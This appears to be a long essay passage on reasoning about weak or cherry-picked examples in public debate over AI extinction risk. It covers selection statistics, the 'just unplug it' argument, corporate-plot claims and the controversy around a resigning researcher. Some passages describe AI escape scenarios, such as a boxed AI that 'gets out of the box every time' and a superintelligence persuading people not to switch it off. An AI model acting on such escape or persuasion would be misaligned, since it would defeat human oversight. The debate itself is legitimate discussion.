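1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2% if cranks are 0.1% of the side, and

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% if they are 10%.

Finding one crank in such a sample favours the higher figure by about 44 to 1, even though a search might have turned up the same person.

Adding more examples strengthens a claim about a group less than it seems to. Alexander made this point in *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), which opens with many real news stories about cardiologists who performed needless surgery, harassed their staff or, in one case, hired a hitman. He then admits that he picked the profession more or less at random, after a cardiologist yelled at him, and that he knows of no evidence that cardiologists are worse than anyone else. He borrows the term "Chinese robber fallacy" from Alyssa Vance, who used it for blaming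 one group for a problem that other groups have just as much. China has over a billion people, so if one in a thousand were a robber, a critic could list a million Chinese robbers without showing that robbery is more common among Chinese people than among others.

The reader needs to know how big the group is to judge how common the examples are. Alexander asks readers to estimate how common police brutality is from the stories they have heard, and then to notice that they don't know whether the country has 100,000 police officers or ten million. Twenty cranks would be alarming in a research group of fifty, but they would be only 0.2% of a group of 10,000 speakers.

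A reader can learn more from how prominent the crank is than from the fact that one exists. If the 10,000 speakers are ranked from most to least prominent, and K cranks are scattered through the list at random, the most prominent crank will on average be in position 10,001/(K + 1). That is about 909th if there are ten cranks, and about tenth if there are a thousand. So if a critic searches hard and cites an anonymous commenter, that is evidence that cranks are rare, which is the inference behind Kevin's Law. A critic who names one of the side's leaders has given some evidence that cranks are common, though this evidence is weaker if the leader became famous for outrageous behaviour, as sometimes happens.

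### What foolish supporters show about a claim

*Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky published in December 2007, argues that how many foolish members a side has is almost no evidence of whether its conclusion is true. People would have formed flying-saucer cults whether or not aliens were visiting the Earth, so the cults are not evidence against aliens, unless aliens would have suppressed them. A person would need as much knowledge to be reliably wrong about yes-or-no questions as to be reliably right.

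AI is similar. Stories about murderous machines are much older than the current technology, so some people would predict a robot apocalypse and others would call it science fiction whether or not the danger were real. The existence of either group is therefore weak evidence about the danger.

This seems to conflict with the ratio of 0.81, under which a bad argument counts slightly against a side. The model behind that figure assumes that unsound sides have worse arguments than sound ones. If both attract the same mixture of foolish supporters, a foolish argument from the crowd has a ratio of 1. The true ratio for a public movement is probably between 0.81 and 1, and close to 1 for casual remarks on social media.

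*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts his main point but adds that a claim's foolish supporters can affect how much weight its next supporter deserves. In its example, one Mormon archaeologist claims that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and another claims that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. The two claims sound equally unlikely, but the second deserves more attention because Mormons have a religious reason to believe the first and no obvious reason to believe the second. The second claim would lose this advantage if a reader discovered a large community of Mormons with a scriptural reason to believe it.

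Learning that many people assert something for bad reasons can cancel the support their testimony gave it, but it can't make the claim less likely than it was before anyone asserted it. A reader who had raised their estimate of AI risk only because so many people seemed alarmed could reasonably lower it again on finding that most of them had got the idea from films, but not below their original estimate. A commenter on the post described a case in which the estimate can fall further, when many motivated people have searched for evidence of something for years and found very little. Their failure to find more, rather than their foolishness, is then the evidence against the claim.

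### When a chosen example tells more than a random one

Selection doesn't always destroy information. In *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), the economists Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen asked whether the highest values from a larger sample tell a decision maker more or less than the same number of values drawn at random. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* (2021) illustrates this with an examiner who can either ask questions at random or let the candidate choose favourites from a longer list.

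Di Tillio and colleagues found that whether selection helps or hurts the decision maker depends on how the data are distributed. Their test uses the reverse hazard rate, which is the density at a given value divided by the probability of getting that value or less. If the ratio of this rate in a better state of the world to the rate in a worse one always rises with the value, selection always helps. If the ratio always falls, selection always hurts. Selection helps when the data are a true value plus normally distributed noise. The best of ten such draws is too high by about 1.54 standard deviations on average, but a reader who knows this can subtract it. The remaining error has a standard deviation 59% as large as that of a single random draw.

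In the model of sound and unsound sides, how much a reader learns from one argument depends on how the speaker chose it. The reader starts at even odds, sees one argument and guesses whichever kind of side is more likely. That guess is wrong 25% of the time with a random argument and 37% of the time with the worst of ten, so a hostile critic's choice is less informative than a random one. With the best of ten, the guess is wrong about one time in 2,000. A sound side's best argument falls below 0.5 only when all ten do, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the even starting odds halve that.

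That last figure is too optimistic for real debates, where clever people can build impressive arguments for false conclusions and nothing caps an unsound side at 0.5. But the ordering is plausible. A side's best argument is usually better evidence of whether the side is right than its worst argument is, and a reader can find it fairly easily because the side is eager to supply it.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a sender who has many true anecdotes about some fact, each equal to the fact plus random noise, and can pass on just one. The receiver then acts on it. Both care about the fact, but the sender wants the receiver's action to be a little higher or lower than the receiver does. A receiver who knows this corrects for the slant, and so isn't misled on average. But the sender still has a reason to pick an anecdote more slanted than the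 receiver expects, and the receiver allows for that too. In equilibrium, a sender with many anecdotes sends one from near the extreme, even if their preferences differ only slightly and an almost perfectly representative anecdote was available.

Extreme anecdotes vary more than typical ones, so the receiver's corrected estimate is less accurate than it could have been. Depending on the distribution, a receiver may do better to listen to a like-minded person who knows very little than to an expert with different preferences. People worried about AI who read only other worried people, and sceptics who read only sceptics, may therefore have a sensible reason for doing so. Haghtalab and colleagues found that the problem goes away if the sender can commit in advance to a rule for choosing anecdotes, as a newspaper with a reputation to protect might, because the sender then picks a representative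 one.

The two economics papers are compatible because they compare the chosen example with different things. Di Tillio and colleagues compare it with a random example, while Haghtalab and colleagues compare it with the one a fair-minded speaker would have picked. An opponent's example can be better than a random one and still much worse than a fair-minded speaker's.

### Where the numbers stop working

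All of these corrections require the reader to know how hard the critic searched. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the receiver knows how many anecdotes the sender has, but a reader of a newspaper column about AI does not know whether the columnist read two essays or two hundred. The table gives the likelihood ratio for soundness when the worst argument a critic found has a strength of 0.05 or 0.3.

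| Arguments the critic looked at | Worst has strength 0.05 | Worst has strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 77 |
| 20 | 1.4 | about 21,000 |

The right-hand column runs from mild evidence against the side to overwhelming evidence for it, and the argument is the same throughout.

Overlap between arguments has the same effect as a smaller search. If all ten arguments rest on one premise and succeed or fail together, the worst of them is no different from a random one, and the ratio returns to 0.5. If the ten amount to three independent arguments, the ratio for a worst strength of 0.3 would be about 1.5 rather than 77. Arguments about AI overlap, so the effective number is smaller than the number of essays.

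Misquotation also distorts what a reader infers. Suppose the worst argument has a strength of 0.3, but the critic's paraphrase makes it look like 0.15. A reader who trusts the paraphrase will calculate a ratio of 2.9. The paraphrase has turned a weak man into a straw man, and the reader unknowingly misses most of the evidence in the side's favour.

The biggest problem with treating a critic's weak example as support for the side it came from is that the critic may not have searched hard for it. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the critic took the first argument to hand instead of searching all ten. For a worst strength of 0.3, the ratio falls from 77 to 2.3. If the chance is 50%, the ratio falls to 0.7, which counts against the side. It falls this far because a mediocre example is itself a sign that the critic didn't look very hard.

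"If that's the worst they can find, we must be right" is usually a bad inference, though it is valid when the opponent is known to be thorough. It is much safer to conclude that a bad example from a hostile source is little evidence either way. Critics could make their examples more informative by saying what they read and how they chose from it, as Gyges did when assembling a canon of sceptical writing.

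## How sceptics are represented by "just unplug it" and other weak arguments

A reader usually can't learn how hard a critic searched for a bad argument. It is easier to find out who made the argument, who chose to answer it, what they concluded, and whether a better one was available at the time.

### "Just unplug it"

Several prominent people have said that humans could switch a dangerous AI off. Michael Shermer, publisher of Skeptic magazine, quoted two of them in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, March 2017). Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, had answered warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by asking whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and "go about turning these computers off". Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, had written in 2014 that there might be a problem "if we fail to pull the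 plug".

The standard rebuttal is that people may by then depend too heavily on the system to switch it off, and that a system much cleverer than they are may anticipate any attempt to do so.

This rebuttal works better against the slogan than against Winfield or Schmidt. Winfield listed five conditions for a catastrophe: humans build an AI equal to themselves, it comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts consuming resources, and humans fail to pull the plug. The rebuttal addresses only the last one. If each condition had a probability of 0.5, given the ones before it, the risk would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the rebuttal were completely right and pulling the plug never worked, the last probability would rise to 1 and the risk would double to about 6%.

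Schmidt's point depends on people noticing the danger in time. Shermer supported it by saying that AI had developed much more slowly than predicted, which left time to build in checks at each stage. In 2017 this was probably a stronger argument than the off switch itself, but it has since weakened. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes AI in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) as going from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. A critic answering Schmidt today would do better to challenge the premise about speed than the one about the off switch.

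The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson gave up the "just unplug it" argument after hearing a reply to it. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), he said he had publicly declared himself unafraid of AI because, if one got out of hand, he could unplug it or, "since this is America", shoot it. He then heard Sam Harris mention this remark on his podcast to a guest, who replied that an AI shut in a box "gets out of the box every time". Tyson had forgotten the guest's name, but it was probably Yudkowsky, whose conversation with Harris is transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). Tyson explained his change of mind by describing chimpanzees who agree to stay out of a dangerous room, then walk in because a human has thrown in a banana, which none of them had imagined anyone would do.

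Two other speakers on the same stage made different sceptical arguments, which Tyson's change of mind didn't affect. John Giannandrea, who led Google's search and AI teams, said that nobody knew how the human brain works and that "we shouldn't get ahead of ourselves". Max Tegmark, a physicist on the panel, answered that engineers built aeroplanes before they could build mechanical birds. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, said that people stop fearing a robot once they see what it can and can't do.

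Tyson dropped the "just unplug it" view in 2018, so it is wrong to cite him as holding it today. He told the story again in February 2026, when Hinton was a guest on his show StarTalk, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). Nobody on the show defended the argument. Tyson's co-host Gary O'Reilly asked, "why don't we unplug it?", and Hinton answered that machines much smarter than people would be able to persuade people not to.

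Other people answer the "just unplug it" argument without saying whose it is. Bostrom introduced it at a TED conference with "you might say", then replied that switching a system off is "not necessarily so easy" once people have grown dependent on it. IBTimes UK headlined its article *AI expert Nick Bostrom* with the claim that a superintelligence "will have no off switch", so readers who saw only the headline got a cruder version of his view.

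In the CNBC article *If AI attempts to take over world*, Kevin Williams (2025) introduced the kill switch as "the idea that it can simply be unplugged" and quoted Hinton and a software company founder on why it wouldn't work. Komando does name two doubters, Musk and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, but Musk's "setup" remark and Michael's warning about a "doom loop" have nothing to do with unplugging.

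Schmidt and Tyson really said "just unplug it", so it isn't a hollow man, though someone who had only seen it in a headline wouldn't know that. Answering it for a general audience is fair, because it is presumably one of the first things newcomers think of.

The idea also has a more serious form. The day after Komando's article appeared, Peter Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that experts were considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it. Wanting to build a reliable off switch is a much stronger position than assuming that one already exists.

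### The corporate plot

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds to some commentators' claim that AI companies warn about extinction to raise their share prices. He describes three versions of it. One is that danger is good advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. Another is that newspaper space given to extinction can't go to plagiarism or water use. The most popular, he says, is regulatory capture, in which governments decide that only a few well-connected companies can be trusted with AI and ban everybody else.

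Alexander calls all these stories "clearly false" and gives three arguments:

1. Experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, along with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. LeCun isn't worried, and he is the one who runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander also lists people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.
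2. The company heads were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long discussion of the danger in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in tech. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer he hoped that competing organizations would cooperate on safety.
3. If these plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb".

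The first two arguments are strong evidence that nobody invented the worry to sell a product. The details are a little loose, since Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but also that Hinton quit a job at Google to speak out. The third argument is the weakest by itself, because companies sometimes adopt dumb plans.

His history of Amodei also gives the cynics some support. He describes a struggle inside OpenAI between a safety faction under Amodei and a business faction under Greg Brockman, the company's president, and says that Brockman usually won. When an adviser proposed a coalition of AI labs to avert an arms race, Brockman reportedly kept asking how to raise more money. If this account is accurate, one leader's sincere fear doesn't reliably explain why a company acts as it does.

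Alexander names none of the "cynical commentators" he is answering, but such people do exist. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a "chorus of Twitter users" who accused people warning about AI of running a paid influence campaign, in some versions to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Johnston, these arguments had gained influence with several politicians and even the White House. He concedes that well-funded groups do promote concern about AI and deserve some suspicion, but also thinks industry insiders are amplifying the accusation for their own reasons. Each side now suspects the other of being a front.

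Even a weak claim needs an answer when it has that much political influence. Alexander also begins by saying that many debates about AI are complicated and hard to resolve, but that this one isn't. This lets readers know there are other arguments, as Brad's remark did in the conversation about gay marriage. His reply is fair by Aikin and Casey's standard, although it would be easier to check if he had quoted somebody.

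It doesn't address several better arguments that sceptics had published in the preceding weeks. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people sounding the alarm are sincere and says that this "isn't just marketing hype". He objects that their sincerity gives nobody else a reason to agree. In his view, they belong to one community, the Rationalists, whose members have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions. He adds that the warnings still produce marketing hype, whatever the speakers intended.

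Alexander's second argument is useless against Karpf, who already agrees with its conclusion. The first has some force, because Hinton and Bengio made their names in mainstream neural network research, and Karpf needs a different explanation for their worry. Karpf also says that "practically the entire" AI safety community is Rationalist, which is a claim about numbers.

Other sceptics are concerned with effects. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. This resembles the regulatory capture story, but it could be true even if every company head were completely honest. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the harms of current AI on reckless experiments by companies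 pursuing superintelligence. If he is right, sincere belief makes the problem worse. Komando's point about Anthropic's reported plan to sell shares also still stands, because she concludes only that people shouldn't rely on one company's word.

### Answering a sceptic by name

Nine days before the post about corporate plots, Alexander had answered a sceptic very differently. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had published an open letter to him that listed four arguments against fearing superintelligence. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, sets out to answer all four in order, starting from Pinker's own words. Pinker chose the arguments himself, so they had passed through the first filter but not the second, and a reader doesn't have to wonder how Alexander selected them.

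Pinker's first argument is that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity running from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that he needs nothing more philosophical than this. He adds that the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills. He also reviews Pinker's earlier predictions. In 2022 both joined an argument about why GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table when someone adds one to two. Alexander, unlike Pinker, expected larger models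 to get past such failures, and GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

This is good evidence that Pinker has underestimated AI, and it weakens the idea that a system's abilities are unrelated. His point about observation and experiment is separate, because a model could be far more capable than the last one and still have to wait three weeks for cells to grow in a dish.

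Pinker had also given critics easier targets. Shermer's 2017 article quotes his suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines" and have no wish to dominate anyone. Alexander started instead with a newer and more serious argument of Pinker's, but he also calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and says how much he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on a stage. A critic can evidently answer the arguments an opponent chose and still make the opponent look unfit for the discussion.

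### Which critics belong on a reading list

Teachers also have to choose which opposing views to present. In 2023 a philosophy instructor posted a fifteen-week syllabus on the forum LessWrong under the title *I designed an AI safety course for a philosophy department*. One commenter pointed out that nearly all the required reading came from the LessWrong and effective altruism communities. The commenter mostly agreed with those communities, but wanted students to be able to tell uncontroversial facts from claims that other faculty would think crazy.

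Another suggestion was to "teach the controversy" by adding articles and tweets by LeCun. Somebody objected that a course should favour the best arguments on every side over those of famous people. The reply was that LeCun's criticisms were "pretty unreasonable", but that he is representative because he is an influential AI expert, "so he's not cherry-picked".

Both have a point. Assigning LeCun's tweets isn't nutpicking, because he is one of the most prominent sceptics. It could still weak-man the sceptics if the tweets were the only sceptical reading and students assumed that nobody had made a better case. An instructor could assign the tweets to show what leading sceptics say in public, and another reading to show their case at its strongest.

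It was less clear what that something else should be. The commenter who favoured LeCun quoted a footnote from Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). Nielsen had looked for a sceptical work as deep as the best writing on the other side, and was surprised not to find one. He recommended three shorter pieces: *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) by Anthony Zador and LeCun, Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), and David Krueger's 2019 list of heuristics suggesting that the case for AI risk fails. The commenter took this as a sign of how little good criticism there was, since Grace and Krueger were "kinda AI safety people playing devil's advocate".

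Critics from inside a field at least know the arguments they are criticizing. Grace, for example, noticed the double meaning of "goal-directed", which is a better objection than many committed sceptics have made. But insiders tend to miss the doubts that outsiders would raise. Karpf's complaint that the whole community shares the same blind spots is unlikely to appear on a list written by one of its members.

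Nielsen also suggested that sceptics may not have bothered to write a serious book because "the sky is not falling" isn't an obvious subject for one. If so, the shortage of sceptical literature in 2023 was little evidence against the sceptics. Courses now have more to choose from, including Thorstad's paper on power-seeking, Barnett and colleagues' essay and the canon that Gyges assembled, so they have much less excuse than in 2023 for representing the sceptics with only a few tweets.

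One participant tried to guess the strongest criticism, and suggested that the world may not offer enough "leverage" for a superintelligence to become much more powerful than people. This resembles Pinker's later point about observation and experiment. The resemblance suggests that someone who disagrees with the sceptics can sometimes work out a serious version of their case without having read one.

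### Builders who want humanity replaced

Critics can also misrepresent unworried people by picking unrepresentative examples. Krueger, who wrote the list of heuristics, has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee why he thinks companies keep racing to build more powerful AI. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he cited the belief that somebody else will do it if they don't, and the desire to make "tons of money". He added that some people also want AI to replace humanity, and see this as the next step in evolution. He said various people in the industry had made many public comments to this effect, and called the attitude "incredibly antisocial".

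Krueger said "some people", so he didn't present those who want humanity replaced as typical. But he gave no names in that answer, and "many public comments" could come from a very small part of a large industry. A politician hearing this for the first time would probably remember the people who want humanity replaced better than the ones who want money.

The summary of Harris's 2026 podcast episode, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, is vaguer. It lists "the psychology of tech CEOs indifferent to extinction risk" as a topic, which could refer to a few chief executives who are indifferent or to chief executives in general. Indifference to extinction is also a lesser charge than hoping for it, and a listener who has heard both charges may easily confuse them.

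Buterin says that anyone who thinks superintelligence could destroy the world within three years, and who sees people with the same belief building it at full speed, will naturally wonder whether they are "some kind of death cult". But he says many people in the leading labs think that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin is very uncomfortable with this plan. He attributes versions of it to a tech entrepreneur called Suhail and to Alexander himself, so readers can look up what both of them wrote.

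Karpf disagrees with Buterin about nearly everything else, since he thinks superintelligence is imaginary. But he describes the heads of the AI companies similarly, as men who have each convinced themselves that the fate of humanity depends on their own company getting there first. Neither writer has measured how common this motive is. Still, two critics with opposite views of the danger attribute the same motive to the builders, and it isn't a wish to see humanity replaced, which is some reason to doubt that the wish is typical.

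People who would welcome AI replacing humanity are also strange representatives of the sceptics. Their forecast is closer to Yudkowsky's than to LeCun's, because they accept that AI could displace humanity. They disagree with people worried about AI risk only about whether that would be bad.

These cases don't show how often critics misrepresent sceptics, because people write about the exchanges that annoy them and rarely about the fair ones. To estimate how common the practice is, a researcher would need to select articles without regard to fairness, such as every article about AI and extinction that one newspaper ran in a year, and count how many answered a named sceptic's main argument.

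## How people who warn about AI are represented by fringe voices and scandals

In 2026, several critics of people who warn about AI focused on particular people: a young researcher who had just resigned, a man accused of attacking an executive's home, and the members of a subculture centred on Berkeley. Critics who misrepresent sceptics of AI risk tend to pick a bad argument instead. Looking into people can be fair when they ask the public to take their word for something, but only some claims about AI depend on trusting the person who makes them.

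### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Within a week his thread had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts that at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI.

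The researcher's claims were narrower than most retellings of them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press.

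That post is about certain people's belief that something could happen. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objects to people who repeat it as a date for human extinction. A forecast that dangerous abilities will exist by 2030 is not a forecast that somebody will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will kill everyone by then. Davila Montenegro sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks, but no basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science. A speaker's admirers can distort a warning in this way as easily as his opponents can.

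Evan Hubinger replied within hours that "Jacob is correct here", in the same post that gave his estimate of more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Stanciuc's otherwise careful article says the company is not on a path to finding a plan, which is more definite than what Hubinger wrote.

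According to paddo, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan to keep building. Staff at other companies spoke up too. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) quotes a former colleague, Will DePue, who had described Coxon to the Wall Street Journal as a "normal researcher". Coxon came forward himself, and senior people in his field endorsed much of what he said, so he wasn't a crank whom opponents had found to embarrass people worried about AI. Those who endorsed him also came forward by choice, so their agreement is a poor guide to what their silent colleagues think.

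Some news reports made it easy to see that Coxon wasn't alone. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) mentions in its opening summary that a senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon.

### The suspicion of a campaign

By 10 September, Stauffer (2026) had pointed out to conservative readers in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. The researcher Parker Thayer gave the most detailed version of this suspicion in a thread that Ough (2026) describes in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*.

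Thayer called Coxon's posts the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI into oblivion. He found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" spread the posts in the first minutes, when the site's algorithm gives attention the most weight. He said these people belonged to the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies. These networks include Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn of Skype partly funds. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Thayer also thought it suspiciously convenient that Coxon came forward so close to the release of a radical AI bill.

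Elon Musk answered that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" went back a long time, and that Coxon was "just the match that lit the fire". Musk owns a competing AI company, so he too can be accused of arguing from financial interest.

The early sharing is weak evidence of an organized campaign. People who already feared AI would have shared an insider's dramatic resignation whether or not anybody had organized it, so the first few minutes would look much the same either way. The timing is only slightly better evidence, because politicians and activists were arguing about AI for most of 2026 and a resignation in almost any month would have fallen close to some bill.

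The investments deserve more attention. If Moskovitz's foundation holds a large stake in Anthropic and also pays for organizations that judge Anthropic's safety, readers should know about both. According to Ough, Moskovitz and Tallinn say they invested to help steer a company that presented itself as more careful than OpenAI. That may be true, but they still have a conflict of interest because they gain if the company grows.

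Thayer's two accusations don't fit together well. Regulatory capture benefits incumbents only if they survive the rules. Rules that regulated AI "into oblivion" would wipe out Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investments along with everyone else's, and Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence. A critic has to specify which kind of regulation the supposed campaign was for.

Bass (2026) took the financial argument further in a post that called for a congressional investigation. He says that the Anthropic shares held by Moskovitz's Good Ventures Foundation rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months. He also says that the foundation is the main funder of a network that includes METR, which evaluates AI models for danger, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He argues that as the shares rise, there is more money for warnings about AI and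 for the evaluators who offer a remedy, so the warnings get louder whatever the facts are.

This is a real argument about incentives, and somebody could test it by comparing what the network's members publish with what unconnected evaluators and journalists publish. But Bass also writes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". By his own account, METR gets money from organizations that depend on a foundation that holds Anthropic shares. That is a much less direct connection than a salary. He then moves from funding to personal connections, observing that the people in these organizations all come from one community and move from job to job within it, and concludes, "That's what Jacob Coxon is."

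A more specific allegation appeared on 24 September in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, a Pirate Wires post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organization, but the post's unnamed sources said his interviews were being booked by DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety figures. One source said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to overlap with Coxon's resignation.

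If the report is accurate, it is the kind of evidence that Thayer's thread lacked, because advance bookings are hard to explain without a plan. It would also make Coxon less credible, since he had denied having such help. But the timing of the help would matter, because somebody who hires a publicist after 100 million people have read his posts isn't hiding a plot. The next day Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, presented the story to RedState's readers as proof, although the "receipts" were claims that anonymous sources had made to another publication.

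None of this affects whether Hubinger and Amodei meant what they said, and a professionally promoted warning can still be sincere and correct.

### Coxon's pay, his experience and his friends

People also reasonably asked whether Coxon stood to gain. He gave Axios a reasonable answer, saying that he would not profit from a rise in Anthropic's value because he had left before his shares vested (Pearl, 2026, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*).

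The political analyst Ian Bremmer questioned Coxon's expertise. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could reach so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Expertise is relevant to how far anyone should trust an insider. But the six weeks, which other accounts put at up to four months, cover only Coxon's time at Anthropic, so Bremmer left out nearly all of the three years.

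The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, wrote the longest case against Coxon. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon is sincere and technically excellent, but disputes the order of events in the press, which described a programmer who became frightened by what he was building. Goertzel says that Coxon was a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021 and received a grant from a Good Ventures scholarship programme in 2022. He gives the amount as $20,159 but describes the exact figure as online gossip. The fellowship and the grant would connect Coxon with effective altruism before he worked on a frontier model. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes AI risk very seriously.

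The order does matter. Outsiders learn more about a lab from someone whose mind changed because of what he saw there than from someone who arrived and left worried. *Who is Jacob Coxon* supports Goertzel on this, since it says that Coxon came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school.

Other parts of the essay rely on guilt by association. Goertzel digresses to remind readers that the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried came out of the same movement. He says it would be unfair to tar all effective altruists with Bankman-Fried's crimes, and then says that the connection is no coincidence. Fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange has no bearing on what Coxon heard at Anthropic. An opponent could as easily connect Goertzel with any disgraced person who hoped for human-level AI.

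Many critics did not bring up Coxon's associates. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon fails to say what people should do about the danger. That is a fair criticism of a public campaigner, though someone can warn of a danger without knowing how to stop it. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argue that incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

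Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts with the suspicious timing of the companies' share sales but soon makes a better point. He defines risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability: how likely the harmful event is, how much is at stake, and how easily the event would damage it. With extinction the exposure is enormous, but the hazard in these warnings is just "AI", which is too vague to support an estimate. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, follows the same order in a ruder tone, accusing Coxon of "huffing the fumes" before promising to address his statements directly. The insult has no bearing on whatever arguments follow.

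### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which is illustrated with a surveillance image of the attempt, reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising and had begun to lead to real incidents.

The essay *On AI Doom* names the accused man as Daniel Moreno-Gama. It says he was carrying documents setting out his belief that the leading AI companies are driving humanity towards near-certain extinction. It argues that his actions were extreme but his beliefs were "not that far out of whack" with those of leading figures, though it doesn't present him as a typical worried person. As evidence it cites Amodei's 25% estimate for a really bad outcome, Musk's 20% estimate for extinction, and a 2015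 remark by Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

These examples don't support the comparison very well. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% thinks it probably won't happen, which is far from believing that extinction is nearly certain. Altman's remark sounds like a joke. The list also includes the victim of the petrol bomb attack and two of his competitors, all of whom responded to the danger they described by founding or running AI companies. If people with similar beliefs can act so differently, the beliefs alone don't explain the attack.

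A better argument that alarming rhetoric is partly responsible for violence is based on audience size. If one listener in ten million responds to a warning about extinction with violence, an audience of 100 million will include ten such people. Speakers with audiences that large can foresee this, so they have reason to condemn violence plainly and avoid calling executives murderers. This holds even if the warning is true, because true warnings can also provoke people.

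By the same numbers, the attacker is one person in ten million, so he tells an audience nothing about the other 9,999,999. A critic can ask people worried about AI to choose their words carefully, or can present a violent man as typical of them, but the reasoning behind the request undermines that portrayal.

Some critics argue that anyone who really expected extinction would turn to violence, so the peaceful majority must be insincere or inconsistent. This assumes that violence would work. After an attack on one executive, every other company would still be building AI, the industry would probably gain sympathy, and governments would find it harder to agree on limits. Someone who believes the risk is very high could reject violence for these practical reasons alone, apart from the ordinary moral ones.

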